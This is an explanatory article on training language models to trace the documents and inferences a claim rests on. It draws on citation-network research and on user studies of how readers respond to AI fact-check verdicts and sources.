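# Training language models to report what a claim rests on instead of a verdict

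## What does it mean to report what a claim rests on?

When someone asks a language model whether a claim is true, the model usually answers with a verdict, such as "true", "false", "disputed" or "well documented". It could instead report the claim's dependency chain, meaning the documents and observations the claim rests on, the inferences people drew from them, and the places where several documents trace back to one origin. Research on training models to do this is new, and draws on the study of citations in science and the statistics of non-independent evidence.

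### A closed bridge

In an invented example, a town's bridge has closed, and six web pages state that it closed because of a cracked beam. One page is the report of an inspector who examined the beam. The town council quoted that report in a press release, two newspapers wrote stories from the release, and a blogger cited both newspapers. The sixth page is by an engineer who measured the crack separately and had seen none of the other pages. The county decided to close the bridge and has published nothing. Neither the inspector nor the engineer had any part in that decision.

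So there are six pages, but only two people ever looked at the beam. A model that has read all six might answer the question "Why did the bridge close?" with a verdict:

> It closed because of a cracked beam. This is well documented.

It might add a flat list of citations:

> It closed because of a cracked beam. Sources: inspection report, council press release, two newspaper stories, blog post, engineer's measurement.

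Or it might report the dependency chain:

> An inspector and an engineer separately found a crack in a beam. The press release, both newspaper stories and the blog post are all based on the inspector's report and add no observations. The county ordered the closure, but none of these pages comes from the county, so it is an inference that the crack is the reason.

The list gives a reader more to work with than the verdict does, but it may also lead the reader to count six entries as six separate inspections. Adding a confidence figure to a verdict still leaves only a verdict. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, the researchers told participants that a verdict is a judgment, based on the available evidence, about whether a claim is true or false, and that a certainty score of 99% meant very high confidence in that judgment. A model could report 99% certainty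 in its verdict on the bridge, and the reader would still not know whether six people had inspected the beam or one.

The chain is a small graph. Read each arrow as "rests on":

```
closed because of the crack -> a beam was cracked + the bridge closed  (inference)
a beam was cracked          -> inspection report                       (origin)
a beam was cracked          -> engineer's measurement                  (origin)
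the bridge closed           -> inspection report, engineer's measurement
press release               -> inspection report                       (relay)
newspaper story A           -> press release                           (relay)
newspaper story B           -> press release                           (relay)
blog post                   -> newspaper stories A and B               (relay)
```

The statement at the top left is the claim. Each arrow is a link, a step at which one document or statement rests on another. The inspection report and the engineer's measurement are origins, where the chain stops because somebody observed the world directly instead of relying on another document. The press release, the newspaper stories and the blog post are relays, which repeat a claim without adding an observation. The top row is an inference, a step that somebody reasoned out and nobody observed.

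The inference that the crack caused the closure is the easiest part to overlook. All six pages contain the word "because", so a reader who checks every citation will find the full claim every time. But the inspector and the engineer saw only a crack and a closed bridge, and each inferred the link between them. If the county had closed the bridge because of a flood warning, both observations could be accurate and the claim would still be false.

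*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests language models on fictional cases structured like the bridge example, though harsher. In its running example, several pages give the founding year of a place called Veramoor as 1204, and the citations lead back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered "1204, widely documented." Anthropic's Claude Opus traced the date to "a single anonymous guess."

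Their definitions also apply to the bridge. They distinguish testimony (a report from a source that directly established the fact) from hearsay (a report that has passed through at least one intermediary who did not). A reader can't tell from the wording alone which of these a page contains, and has to follow the link upstream to find out. For example, a newspaper's "an official told us the beam had cracked" is testimony if the official was the inspector and hearsay if it was the council's press officer. Relays can also hide a common origin. Every page may cite the origin directly, in a star pattern, or two lines of citation may look separate and meet only at the root. Jiao and colleagues call the second pattern fake corroboration, and the blogger's two newspapers are an example of it.

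A claim can have several independent origins that are all poor. Two passers-by who each glanced at the beam from the riverbank, for example, would be separate origins, but neither would be a good source. Under the rules Jiao and colleagues set for their test, independent sources do not entitle a model to assert a claim outright if they are unverified.

### Documents, support and cause

The bridge graph shows which documents drew on which others, and it would be accurate even if no language model existed. Once a model writes a sentence about the bridge, the sentence's "source" can also mean a document that supports it or a document that led the model to write it.

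Support is a relation between texts, and the usual test for it is entailment. A document entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the document must also accept the sentence. "The inspector found a crack four millimetres wide in the north beam" entails "a beam was cracked" but not "the bridge closed because of the crack". Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call supporting sources corroborative, and list entailment beside two stricter tests, a word-for-word match and a paraphrase that keeps the truth conditions. These tests compare only the source and the sentence, so a corroborative source stays valid if a different model produces the same sentence, even if that model never read the source.

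All six bridge pages, including the blog post, pass this test because each contains the sentence. A system that checks only for support therefore has no basis for ranking the inspector above the blogger.

What led a model to write something depends on the particular model and the information available to it. A model draws partly on what it learned in training and partly on its context, the text it can read when it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches documents that seem relevant and adds them to the context, and the model uses them to help it answer. Worledge and colleagues describe one set-up in which the system fetches a hundred passages, keeps the few most relevant and instructs the model to cite those it uses.

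Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the parts of the context that caused a given statement, and they check by removal. If a passage mattered, taking it out should make the model less likely to write the same thing. For a single passage *s* and a statement *R*, the measure is

log p(*R* | context) − log p(*R* | context without *s*),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to *R*. A large drop marks *s* as a cause. Worledge and colleagues apply the same idea to training data, where the comparison is with a model that never trained on the document. Their example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model without the document would answer "at least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed to the answer. If it would answer "3,475,000 meters", the document did not, because the meaning is unchanged.

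Support and cause differ most clearly when a model misreads something. If the inspector wrote four millimetres and the model writes four centimetres, no page supports the model's sentence, so a search for support finds nothing. Removing the inspector's report would still change what the model writes, so the removal test finds the passage that the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give such misreadings as a reason to look for causes.

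All three can also point to different pages at once. Suppose the search returns only the blog post, which mentions the inspection report by name, and the model writes that the bridge closed because of a cracked beam and cites the inspection report. The claim rests on the inspector and the engineer, and on an inference. The inspection report supports the sentence, but the blog post caused the model to write it, and the model never opened the report. Researchers call this a failure of citation faithfulness.

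Worledge and colleagues fit support and cause into one definition. Given statements *z*, candidate sources *s*, a scoring function *v* and a threshold α, the attributions are the set

{(*z*, *s*) : *v*(*z*, *s*) ≥ α}.

The set holds supporting documents if *v* measures entailment, or causes of the output if *v* measures how far the output would change without *s*. Either way, *v* takes one source at a time, and nothing in the formula represents one source resting on another. An optional relevance score comes closest, since a user could use it to rank primary sources above derivative ones, but a dependency chain needs links between the sources themselves.

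### What training adds

A model trained only to predict text has no particular habit of citing anything. Developers add such habits by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own answers, a person or a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training shifts the model towards answers that score higher.

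Developers had used both methods to teach citing well before anyone tried to teach tracing. According to Worledge and colleagues, the developers of GopherCite, a system that quotes passages from the web, asked people which pieces of evidence they preferred, fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples and then applied reinforcement learning. The developers of WebGPT used human feedback to fine-tune GPT-3 to find sources with a text-based browser. In the six citing systems that Worledge and colleagues review, sources are tested for entailment, paraphrase or similarity between the question and the passage. Under a reward based on these tests, a model that cites the blog post for the claim about the bridge does as well as one that cites the inspector.

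*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement called provenance binding. The system attaches a pointer to each assertion as structured data that a program can look up, because a model can make up a citation that it writes in its text. In retrieval-augmented generation, the pointer would identify the document behind the assertion. If the model had invented the assertion, the pointer would lead nowhere or to a document that does not support it, and a check could catch either problem. The pointer covers only the link from the model's sentence to a page. If that page is the blog post, the pointer does not cover the three other links between the post and the inspector's report.

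### Where the idea comes from

People tried to record what claims rest on long before they could ask a language model to do it. A reference list shows that one work cites another but not why. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* (Shotton, 2010) addresses this with an ontology, meaning a fixed vocabulary that software can read. Version 1.6 has 23 relations between a citing and a cited work, some factual ("uses data from", "uses method in") and some rhetorical ("confirms", "disagrees with", "refutes"). One citation can have several relations, and whoever applies the labels decides which ones fit. The relations link whole documents, so they would connect the blog post to the newspapers without showing which statement had passed between them.

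*Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014) describes a format for recording what supports individual statements in biomedical papers. At minimum, a micropublication contains a statement and the name of whoever made it. A fuller one can also include other statements that support the claim, the data that support those statements and the methods that support the data. A single relation, "supports", joins all of these. It is transitive, so a method that supports some data also supports any statement the data support. Within one micropublication, the support relations form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows never lead back to their starting point, with the claim at its root.

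The same structure shows which claims an objection affects. Someone who showed that the engineer's gauge was faulty would challenge the measurement directly and, through it, the statement that the beam was cracked. Because authors reword what they repeat, Clark and colleagues let an annotator group statements of nearly the same meaning under one representative wording. Without this grouping, someone tracing a claim would be unable to follow it past the first paraphrase.

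Clark and colleagues were arguing against a leaner format, the nanopublication, which stores a single formal assertion with a note of where it came from. Their example is "mosquitos transmit malaria". That assertion is adequate on its own today, but a scientist in the late nineteenth century, when the question was open, would have needed the evidence to judge it. Clark and colleagues also acknowledged the obstacle to any scheme of this kind, which is that authors have an incentive to publish their claims but little incentive to formalise them. Experiments with structured abstracts had faltered for this reason.

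Language models might help with that obstacle by doing the clerical work that authors would not. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, outlines five tools for judging what to trust, one of which is provenance tracing. A reader who met a claim in a news article or a model's answer could open its "complete epistemic genealogy": the chain of citations, the original data, the methodological assumptions and a reliability score for each link. Software would break documents into single claims, follow their citations and estimate the links that nobody wrote down. It would then compute reliability along the chain, checking for circular citation and conflicts of interest. Public databases would store the results and accept endorsements and objections, and people and other programs could browse them through an interface. Model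 outputs without sources would count as weak sources.

Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier but warns that errors may accumulate as a model follows a chain of links. In the bridge example, three links lead from the blog post to the inspection report. If a model got each link right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all three right about 86% of the time.

In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Goldhaber and Sourbut propose what they call a full epistemic stack, a set of layers that build on one another as software layers do. One layer gathers observations and records who made them. Another holds structure, by which they mean where a claim came from and the debate around it, including counterarguments. A third is for assessment, where people or programs decide what to believe. They want chatbots to have access to the structure, so that an answer can direct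 people to the main points of evidence and contention.

The two proposals differ on who should judge reliability. Forethought puts a reliability score on every link, which puts many small verdicts inside the chain, and concedes that credibility is more subjective than citation. Goldhaber and Sourbut would keep the structure as free of opinion as possible and let users decide what to trust. They argue that people reason differently and will reject a system that imposes one set of rules. Their approach better fits the goal of reporting a chain instead of a verdict, but it leaves more work to the reader, and they expect that most people, most of the time, would not bother to look. Neither proposal includes a test of whether software can build such chains accurately or whether readers benefit from them.

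The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), where Goldhaber and Sourbut were colleagues, has since tried to get parts of the stack built. In 2026 it set aside about $200,000 in prizes for AI-assisted methods of investigating hard questions, with entries due by 19 July. One of its three case studies is the origin of COVID-19, on which, FLF notes, six independent Bayesian analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude. A reader learns little from any one of those six numbers without seeing which assumptions drove it. The competition's *Judging Criteria* give credit for making "load-bearing evidence visible". In the bridge example, that evidence would be two measurements of a beam and an inference about the county's reasoning.

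## Why report the chain instead of a verdict, and do readers judge better with it?

There are four main reasons to report a chain. Its links are easier to check than the whole claim, and it keeps evidence that a verdict leaves out. People who disagree about the claim can often agree about which document drew on which. Readers who can see where the evidence came from should also weigh it better. Researchers have run experiments that bear on this last prediction.

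### Are links easier to check than claims?

A reader who knows nothing about bridges can check whether a newspaper story rests on the press release by comparing the two. It is harder to check whether the bridge closed because of a cracked beam, because the reader would have to find out why the county acted, and the county has published nothing. If every link holds, the reader only has to judge the few origins the claim rests on. Links are also useful for training a model, because a program or a hired annotator can mark them one at a time.

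The objection is that "this passage supports that sentence" is itself a small verdict. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that makes many such verdicts. It splits a language model's answer and the scientific papers behind it into single claims, then matches the two sets. It flags evidence in the answer as possibly unsupported when a similarity score falls below 0.55, a threshold they chose after trying five examples. Someone who sees the flag cannot easily tell whether the model made a mistake or the papers don't cover the point.

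One can reply that a link is a smaller verdict than the whole claim. When a link connects two documents, a reader who doubts it can open both and often settle the matter in minutes, and a wrong link affects only the claims that depend on it. This works much less well for an inference. No page records the county's reasons for closing the bridge, so the step from "the beam was cracked" to "that is why the bridge closed" is about as hard to check as the original claim. The chain does at least show the reader which step is hard to check.

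### What does a verdict leave out?

What a reader should conclude depends on the evidence and also on how likely the claim seemed beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. A verdict combines the two, and the prior in it is the model's. In terms of odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence,

where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

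Suppose a model reports 90% confidence that the crack closed the bridge, which is odds of 9 to 1. The evidence multiplied the model's odds by nine if it started at even odds, but only by three if it started at 3 to 1. A reader who knows that this county usually closes bridges because of floods might start at 1 to 4. Given the same evidence, that reader should end up at 9 to 4 (about 69%) in the first case and 3 to 4 (about 43%) in the second. The reader can't tell which case applies, because the model reports 90% in both.

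The chain is also useful when the evidence changes. If the inspector withdraws the report, a reader with the chain can see that the four pages based on it have lost their support, but that the engineer's measurement is unaffected. A reader told only "this is well documented" would have to ask again, and might not know there was a reason to.

Many readers, however, just want an answer. Someone deciding whether to leave early because of the detour doesn't need to know who measured the beam. Forethought asks whether enough people care about provenance for tracing tools to spread widely, and answers that a tool can help people who never open it, as weather satellites help many people although almost nobody looks at the data directly. Journalists, specialists and other programs could use the chains on everyone else's behalf. They could also work out a verdict from a chain, but not the reverse.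 This is a good reason for a model to produce and store the chain, but a weaker reason to show it to every reader, since most would still get their verdict from somebody else.

### Can people agree on the links when they dispute the claim?

Suppose a town's residents disagree about whether the council neglected a bridge. A model that labels the claim of neglect "true" will lose the trust of those who think it false, and a developer who trains a model on such labels has to decide whose to use. Both sides may still agree that a newspaper took its account from the council's press release. Relations between documents, such as this one, could therefore give developers a firmer basis for training than truth labels, and give readers on either side something they can accept.

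But the model has to choose which links to show. If it leaves out the engineer, the claim about the crack appears to have one origin. If it adds the two passers-by who glanced at the beam, the claim appears to have four. Every link could be accurate in both versions. *Show me the evidence* warns that an explanation built on cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive.

A developer can limit this by stating a rule in advance, for example that the chain covers every page the search returned. A critic can then name a missing document, which is more definite than arguing over whether the claim is "true". This doesn't settle every dispute, because contested claims often depend on an inference. Documents can show that a council postponed one inspection, but a reader has to infer whether it "neglected" its bridge. A chain can mark that step as an inference and show what it rests on, but the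 residents will still disagree about it.

### Do readers follow a verdict when it is wrong?

Chains can help readers weigh evidence only if readers tend to follow wrong verdicts, since otherwise there is little to correct. Readers must also look at the sources when they have the chance and give less weight to pages that share an origin.

Si, Goyal and colleagues ran an early comparison that included a condition with no verdict, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They recruited 80 crowdworkers, 16 for each of five conditions, and asked each person to judge 20 claims as true or false. Half the claims were true, and all came from a dataset of statements that people wrote, based on Wikipedia, to fool other people. One group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, the third an explained verdict from GPT-3.5, the fourth both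 the passages and the explained verdict, and the fifth GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides.

Overall, the passages and the explained verdict did about equally well. People were right 73% of the time with the passages and 74% with the verdict, against 59% with neither. The verdict was much quicker, at about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But GPT-3.5 was wrong about 22% of the claims, and the averages hide what happened then:

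| What participants saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages, no verdict | 79% | 54% |
| Explained verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explained verdict | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong verdict did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, which suggests that they were not telling the two apart.

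The same figures give a rough idea of how accurate a model must be before readers do better with its explained verdict than with the passages alone. If the model is right with probability *p*, readers who see the explained verdict are right with probability 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*), and readers who see only the passages are right with probability 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 0.70, and GPT-3.5 was a little above that at 0.78. If a model were right 95% of the time, readers would be right about 84% of the time with the explained verdict and 78% with only the passages. This calculation assumes that people would respond to a better model in the same way, and 16 people per condition is a small sample. Even so, it counts against withholding verdicts, because the more accurate the model is, the more an average reader gains by simply believing it. The case for reporting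 the chain then comes to depend on the questions that models still get wrong.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 on a much larger group. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants had to read ChatGPT's fact-checks, some could choose to, some read fact-checks written by people, and a control group saw only the headlines. One outcome was

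discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed.

ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but its fact-checks did not improve discernment. Among people who had to read them, discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the trouble came from the true headlines, of which ChatGPT confirmed three, called four false and was unsure about thirteen. Belief in the true headlines it called false fell by about 13 points. Belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by about 9 points, so people seem to have taken "unsure" as mild support.

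In many of those unsure cases, ChatGPT wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information about it. A chain for such an answer would be empty, which might have warned readers more clearly. People can evidently benefit from a good fact-check, since the human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mainly by raising belief in true headlines.

Both experiments used a model that is now very old. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used answers that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, generated in 2024, and attributed them to a fictional assistant called Theta. Each of 308 US adults answered eight factual questions after seeing Theta's answers, half of which were wrong. An answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both an explanation and links.

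When Theta was wrong, participants who saw only its answer were right 22% of the time. An explanation lowered that to 17%, while sources raised it to 32%. When Theta was right, accuracy rose from 67% to 78% with an explanation and to 73% with sources. If Theta's right and wrong answers are weighted equally, accuracy averages about 45% with the bare answer, 48% with an explanation and 53% with sources. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the low scores are weak evidence about everyday use, and the comparison between explanations and sources is more informative. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right, while sources improved accuracy in both cases.

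### Do readers look at the sources?

Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could have. Clicking seems to have helped. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click them. But participants chose whether to click, so those who did may just have been more careful.

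In *Show me the evidence*, people behaved very differently. The 208 participants each assessed eight claims with an AI verdict and a certainty score, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. For every claim, 64% of participants opened both documents, and only three people opened none. Participants overall accepted 73% of the AI's correct predictions and 36% of its incorrect ones. Their acceptance rate did not differ significantly whether the verdict came with an explanation of the reasons, an explanation of the uncertainty or no explanation.

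The researchers suggest that people read more because the evidence was already on the page, and perhaps because fact-checking felt more serious than answering trivia. There were also only two documents to read. A written explanation seems to have replaced some of the reading. 83% of participants without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one.

Everyone in the main experiment saw a verdict, so it doesn't test withholding one. In the first three pilot sessions, the researchers asked people to decide whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. People often concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a five-minute limit. Three people are not much evidence, but their behavior suggests that readers with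 time and short documents may not need a verdict.

The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and participants often complained about this. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style, or from whether it contained statistics. One wrote that they sided with the AI when the evidence had data from "respectable sources", although nothing in the documents identified any. A dependency chain would give these readers the information they were trying to guess, such as whether a number came from a measurement or from a newspaper quoting a press release.

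### Does greater doubt change what people do?

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, nearly all with a master's degree or doctorate. Each person edited two drafts of about 300 words written by Google's Gemini model. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against critical reviewers. Participants could ask a model questions about the papers as they worked.

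Participants used PaperTrail for one draft. When the model answered a question, coloured cards showed which relevant claims from the papers the answer had included and which it had left out, each with its evidence. For the other draft, they used a standard design in which clicking on a sentence showed the source passage. The standard design therefore already had citations, and PaperTrail added finer detail and showed omissions.

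People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail. Average trust was 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 for the standard design, and the difference was statistically significant. Martin-Boyle and colleagues then looked at whether people had relied on the draft less, which they measured as

reliance = 1 − (word-level edits ÷ length of the longer version),

so that a draft nobody touched would score 1. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, which is no significant difference. Confidence in the finished text did not change significantly either, and people found PaperTrail harder to use.

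So lower trust did not lead to more editing. One likely reason is that participants were short of time. They were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a question. More than half mentioned time pressure in their comments, and one reported relying on the AI more because of it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that learning an unfamiliar interface took attention away from the writing.

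The measure of reliance is also flawed, because someone who checks every claim, finds the draft accurate and leaves it alone gets the same score as someone who reads nothing. Nobody graded the finished texts, so people may have made better edits with PaperTrail without making more of them. With the standard design, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, that correlation was close to zero. Perhaps people using PaperTrail were responding to particular claims instead of to a general feeling about the model, but with 26 participants, the difference between the designs could easily be chance.

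PaperTrail links an answer to papers but does not link the papers to one another. Martin-Boyle and colleagues picked two of the four papers from the reference lists of the other two, so some claims that appeared in several papers may have come from the same source. Participants would have had to find any common origin themselves.

### Do readers notice a shared origin?

Without help, people are not very good at accounting for whether several reports share a source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments with 240 people in each. In the first, participants read short, made-up news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four positive articles that each cited a different expert, and one negative article. A second group read the same set, except all four positive articles cited the same expert. A third group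 read one positive and one negative article. Everyone then rated how much they agreed that the economy would improve, from 0 to 100.

Four articles with four experts raised the rating by 15 points over a single positive article, and four articles with one expert raised it by 13. The experts' names looked like hyperlinks, and participants did well above chance at picking out the names they had seen, so they had noticed the sources but didn't seem to use them.

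Participants may have assumed that journalists check an expert's credentials, so four journalists choosing the same person would be some evidence that the person is good. To make this less plausible, Yousif and colleagues replaced the articles with student essays about a Swedish tax policy. The result hardly changed, with increases of 12 and 11 points. Yousif and colleagues acknowledge that a student might still choose the most convincing source available, so giving relays a little weight may be reasonable. But it is hard to see why they should get nearly as much as independent experts.

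In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether several articles are more believable when they have different primary sources or the same one. Half chose different sources, a third said both were equally believable, and 16% chose the same source. Those who chose different sources then read the articles. Compared with a single positive article, their ratings were 20 points higher with four experts and 14 points higher with one. The six-point gap was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 40 people, too few to rule out that readers modestly discounted articles sharing a source.

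The illusion nearly disappeared when the articles were about a bear on a school campus. Four reports from different witnesses raised confidence by 23 points over one report, while four reports that all relied on the same witness raised it by only 4. People seem to understand that repeating what one person saw doesn't create more witnesses, but they have more trouble when the reports repeat an expert's interpretation of data. This is a problem for dependency chains, because readers are more likely to want one for an expert claim, such as an economic forecast, than for an eyewitness report.

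Later work qualifies the original result but does not overturn it. In a 2025 study, Alister and colleagues gave people mock social media posts that cited either several experts or the same expert repeatedly. On average, people were slightly more confident when the experts were different. A minority of participants produced most of that effect, and only 23% consistently preferred independent sources.

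Economists call the same mistake correlation neglect, meaning that people treat related pieces of information as if they were independent. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), using numbers instead of news articles so they could calculate the right answer. Participants estimated an unknown quantity from the signals of four equally reliable computers, A, B, C and D. In the correlated condition, they saw A's signal directly, and three intermediaries each reported the average of A's signal and one of the others.

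The best estimate gives each computer a weight of one quarter. Someone who simply averages the four numbers on the screen calculates

¼ × [A + (A + B)/2 + (A + C)/2 + (A + D)/2] = ⅝A + ⅛B + ⅛C + ⅛D,

which gives A five times the weight of any other computer. If A reads 20 and the others read 10, the screen shows 20, 15, 15 and 15. The simple average is 16.25, and the correct estimate is 12.5. A participant could get there by doubling each intermediary's number and subtracting A. Many people did not, though others corrected for the overlap, and most had the arithmetic skills to do so. The difficulty was in seeing that there was something to correct.

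### Does it help to state the shared origin?

If people neglect shared origins because they don't think about them, a sentence that points one out should help. Enke and Zimmermann found large effects when they drew participants' attention to the correlation and to the underlying independent signals. But their participants were playing for money, on a well-defined problem with a correct numerical answer.

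The evidence from news articles is less encouraging. In one experiment, Yousif and colleagues told participants in bold type to pay attention to the sources, and made them identify the sources before rating the claim. Ratings for four experts and for one expert still differed by only 3 points, which was not significant. A significant difference did appear when Yousif and colleagues left out the highest and lowest fifth of ratings, and it appeared again when they repeated the experiment. So the reminder may have helped somewhat.

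Saoirse Connor Desai, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, and colleagues had more success in reducing the illusion of consensus. Connor Desai explains in Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* that the illusion shrinks when people learn how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions. In the team's experiments, people favoured independent sources only when the researchers strongly emphasised the independence. So in the bridge example, it may not be enough for a model to point out that four pages repeat the inspector. The model may also need to say that the engineer measured the crack separately and had seen none of the other pages.

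None of these experiments on news articles gave readers a plain statement such as "these four articles all rest on one expert, and none adds new data". Participants had to notice the repeated name and work out what it meant, so it is still unknown whether a plain statement would correct the error. The bear experiment suggests that such a statement would help most if it described the origin as something a particular person did, such as measuring a beam or analysing a survey.

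### A verdict with its chain attached

A model could also give both, with a verdict at the top and the chain below. Forethought sketches something similar, a one-screen "trust digest" that explains why a claim seems reliable or contested and expands into the full chain. This would suit readers who want a quick answer and still let others check it.

The experiments suggest that giving people both sources and an explained verdict helps less than one might hope. In Si and colleagues' study, when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who had both the passages and its explained verdict were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. With only 16 people in each group, that gap could be chance. In Kim and colleagues' study, when Theta was wrong, accuracy was similarly lower with an answer, sources and an explanation (23%) than with just an answer and sources (32%). In both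 studies, text arguing for the wrong answer seems to have reduced the benefit of the sources.

Supporting material can also make people more comfortable with a mistake. When Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing attached, 65% of participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question. When the wrong answer came with an explanation and sources, 26% said so, and participants were more confident in their own answers. A chain attached to a wrong verdict could have the same effect on readers who notice it but never open it.

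People were more careful when an explanation contradicted itself, as three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. They could catch the error without clicking on anything because the numbers were in the text.

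That suggests putting the most important part of the chain in the answer itself. For the bridge, a model could write: "Two people separately found a crack. The other four pages repeat one of them. The county has not given its reasons, but the crack is probably why the bridge closed." This answer still ends with a verdict, marked as an inference, but someone who reads nothing else also learns that two people found the crack independently.

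The order of the chain and the verdict may matter as well. Researchers on decision-making have tried cognitive forcing, in which people must make their own judgment before they see the AI's. A model could give the chain first and its verdict only when the reader asks. This would probably annoy someone who only wants to know about the detour, so it makes more sense for a fact-checker or a scientist reviewing evidence than for everyday questions.

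Si and colleagues suggest that a system show its explanation when it is likely to be right and only the source passages when it is likely to be wrong. The system would need a way to estimate which is more likely. A chain could help, because it contains warning signs that don't depend on the model's confidence. If every page leads back to one unverified origin, or if the main step is an inference that no document supports, the model could leave out the verdict and explain why. It would first have to trace the pages correctly, and models, like people, can count the same source twice. A chain can also mislead the person checking it even when every link is accurate.

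## What have citation graphs shown about widely repeated claims?

Researchers have traced the citations behind several well-known scientific claims by hand. They found that thousands of documents can repeat a claim while very few contain any data on it. The resulting citation graphs could also help train models, because they record where each chain of citations leads.

### Building a graph for one claim

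The neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, called such a graph a claim-specific citation network. An ordinary citation graph includes every reference in a paper, whatever the reason for it. Greenberg's includes only the references that authors attach to statements about one claim. To build one:

1. Choose a claim and decide which wordings count as stating it.
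2. Find every document that states it, and copy out the sentence.
3. Draw an arrow from that document to each one its author cites for the claim, ignoring all other references.
4. Do the same for each cited document, and continue until no arrow leads any further.
5. Read each document to see whether it contains data on the claim, cites others for it, states it without support or doesn't contain it at all.

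The in-degree of a document is the number of arrows that point to it. If *E* is the set of arrows and (*u*, *v*) is an arrow from *u* to *v*, then

in-degree(*v*) = number of documents *u* for which (*u*, *v*) is in *E*.

The out-degree is the number of arrows that leave the document. A document with an out-degree of zero is a terminal node, where the chain stops. In the bridge example, the press release has an in-degree of two, one for each newspaper story, and an out-degree of one. The inspection report is a terminal node, and so is the engineer's page, which nobody cites. Both are origins, but a chain can also stop at a writer who gave no source, or at a document that doesn't contain the claim. Greenberg calls a citation to such a document a dead end.

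A path is any unbroken chain of citations. If A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C. The bridge pages have five citations but eleven paths. The number of paths grows quickly because each new citation also forms a longer path with every path that leaves the cited document.

The share of paths that end without support is the number that end at a terminal node that doesn't support the claim, divided by the number that reach any terminal node. In the bridge example, five paths reach a terminal node, and all of them end at the inspection report. If the press release had also cited the council's maintenance schedule, which doesn't mention a crack, there would be ten such paths, and half would end at the schedule, without support.

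Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, give a formula that counts documents instead:

share = documents with a path to an unsupported terminal node ÷ all documents in the network.

In the altered bridge example, four of the seven documents, or 57%, lead to the schedule. The same four also lead to the inspection report, so the shares for good and bad endings add up to more than 100%. Puy and colleagues call their results shares of paths. Their networks have fewer citations than documents, which limits this overlap, but the share of paths can still differ from the share of documents.

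### Beta amyloid in muscle

Greenberg studied a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers stated that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. A database search found 766 papers that might mention the claim. Of these, 242 addressed it, and they cited one another 675 times.

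Only ten papers had primary data on whether the protein and its precursors were abnormally present in the muscle. The four that supported the claim all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands.

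Greenberg identified three distortions that made the claim look better supported than it was. The first was citation bias, in which authors ignore papers that conflict with a claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to primary data, about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't fully explain this, because the group behind the supportive papers also wrote two of the neglected ones. In one of these, the group reported that immune cells invading the muscle produced beta amyloid and that this also happened in other inflammatory muscle diseases, but it never cited those data again.

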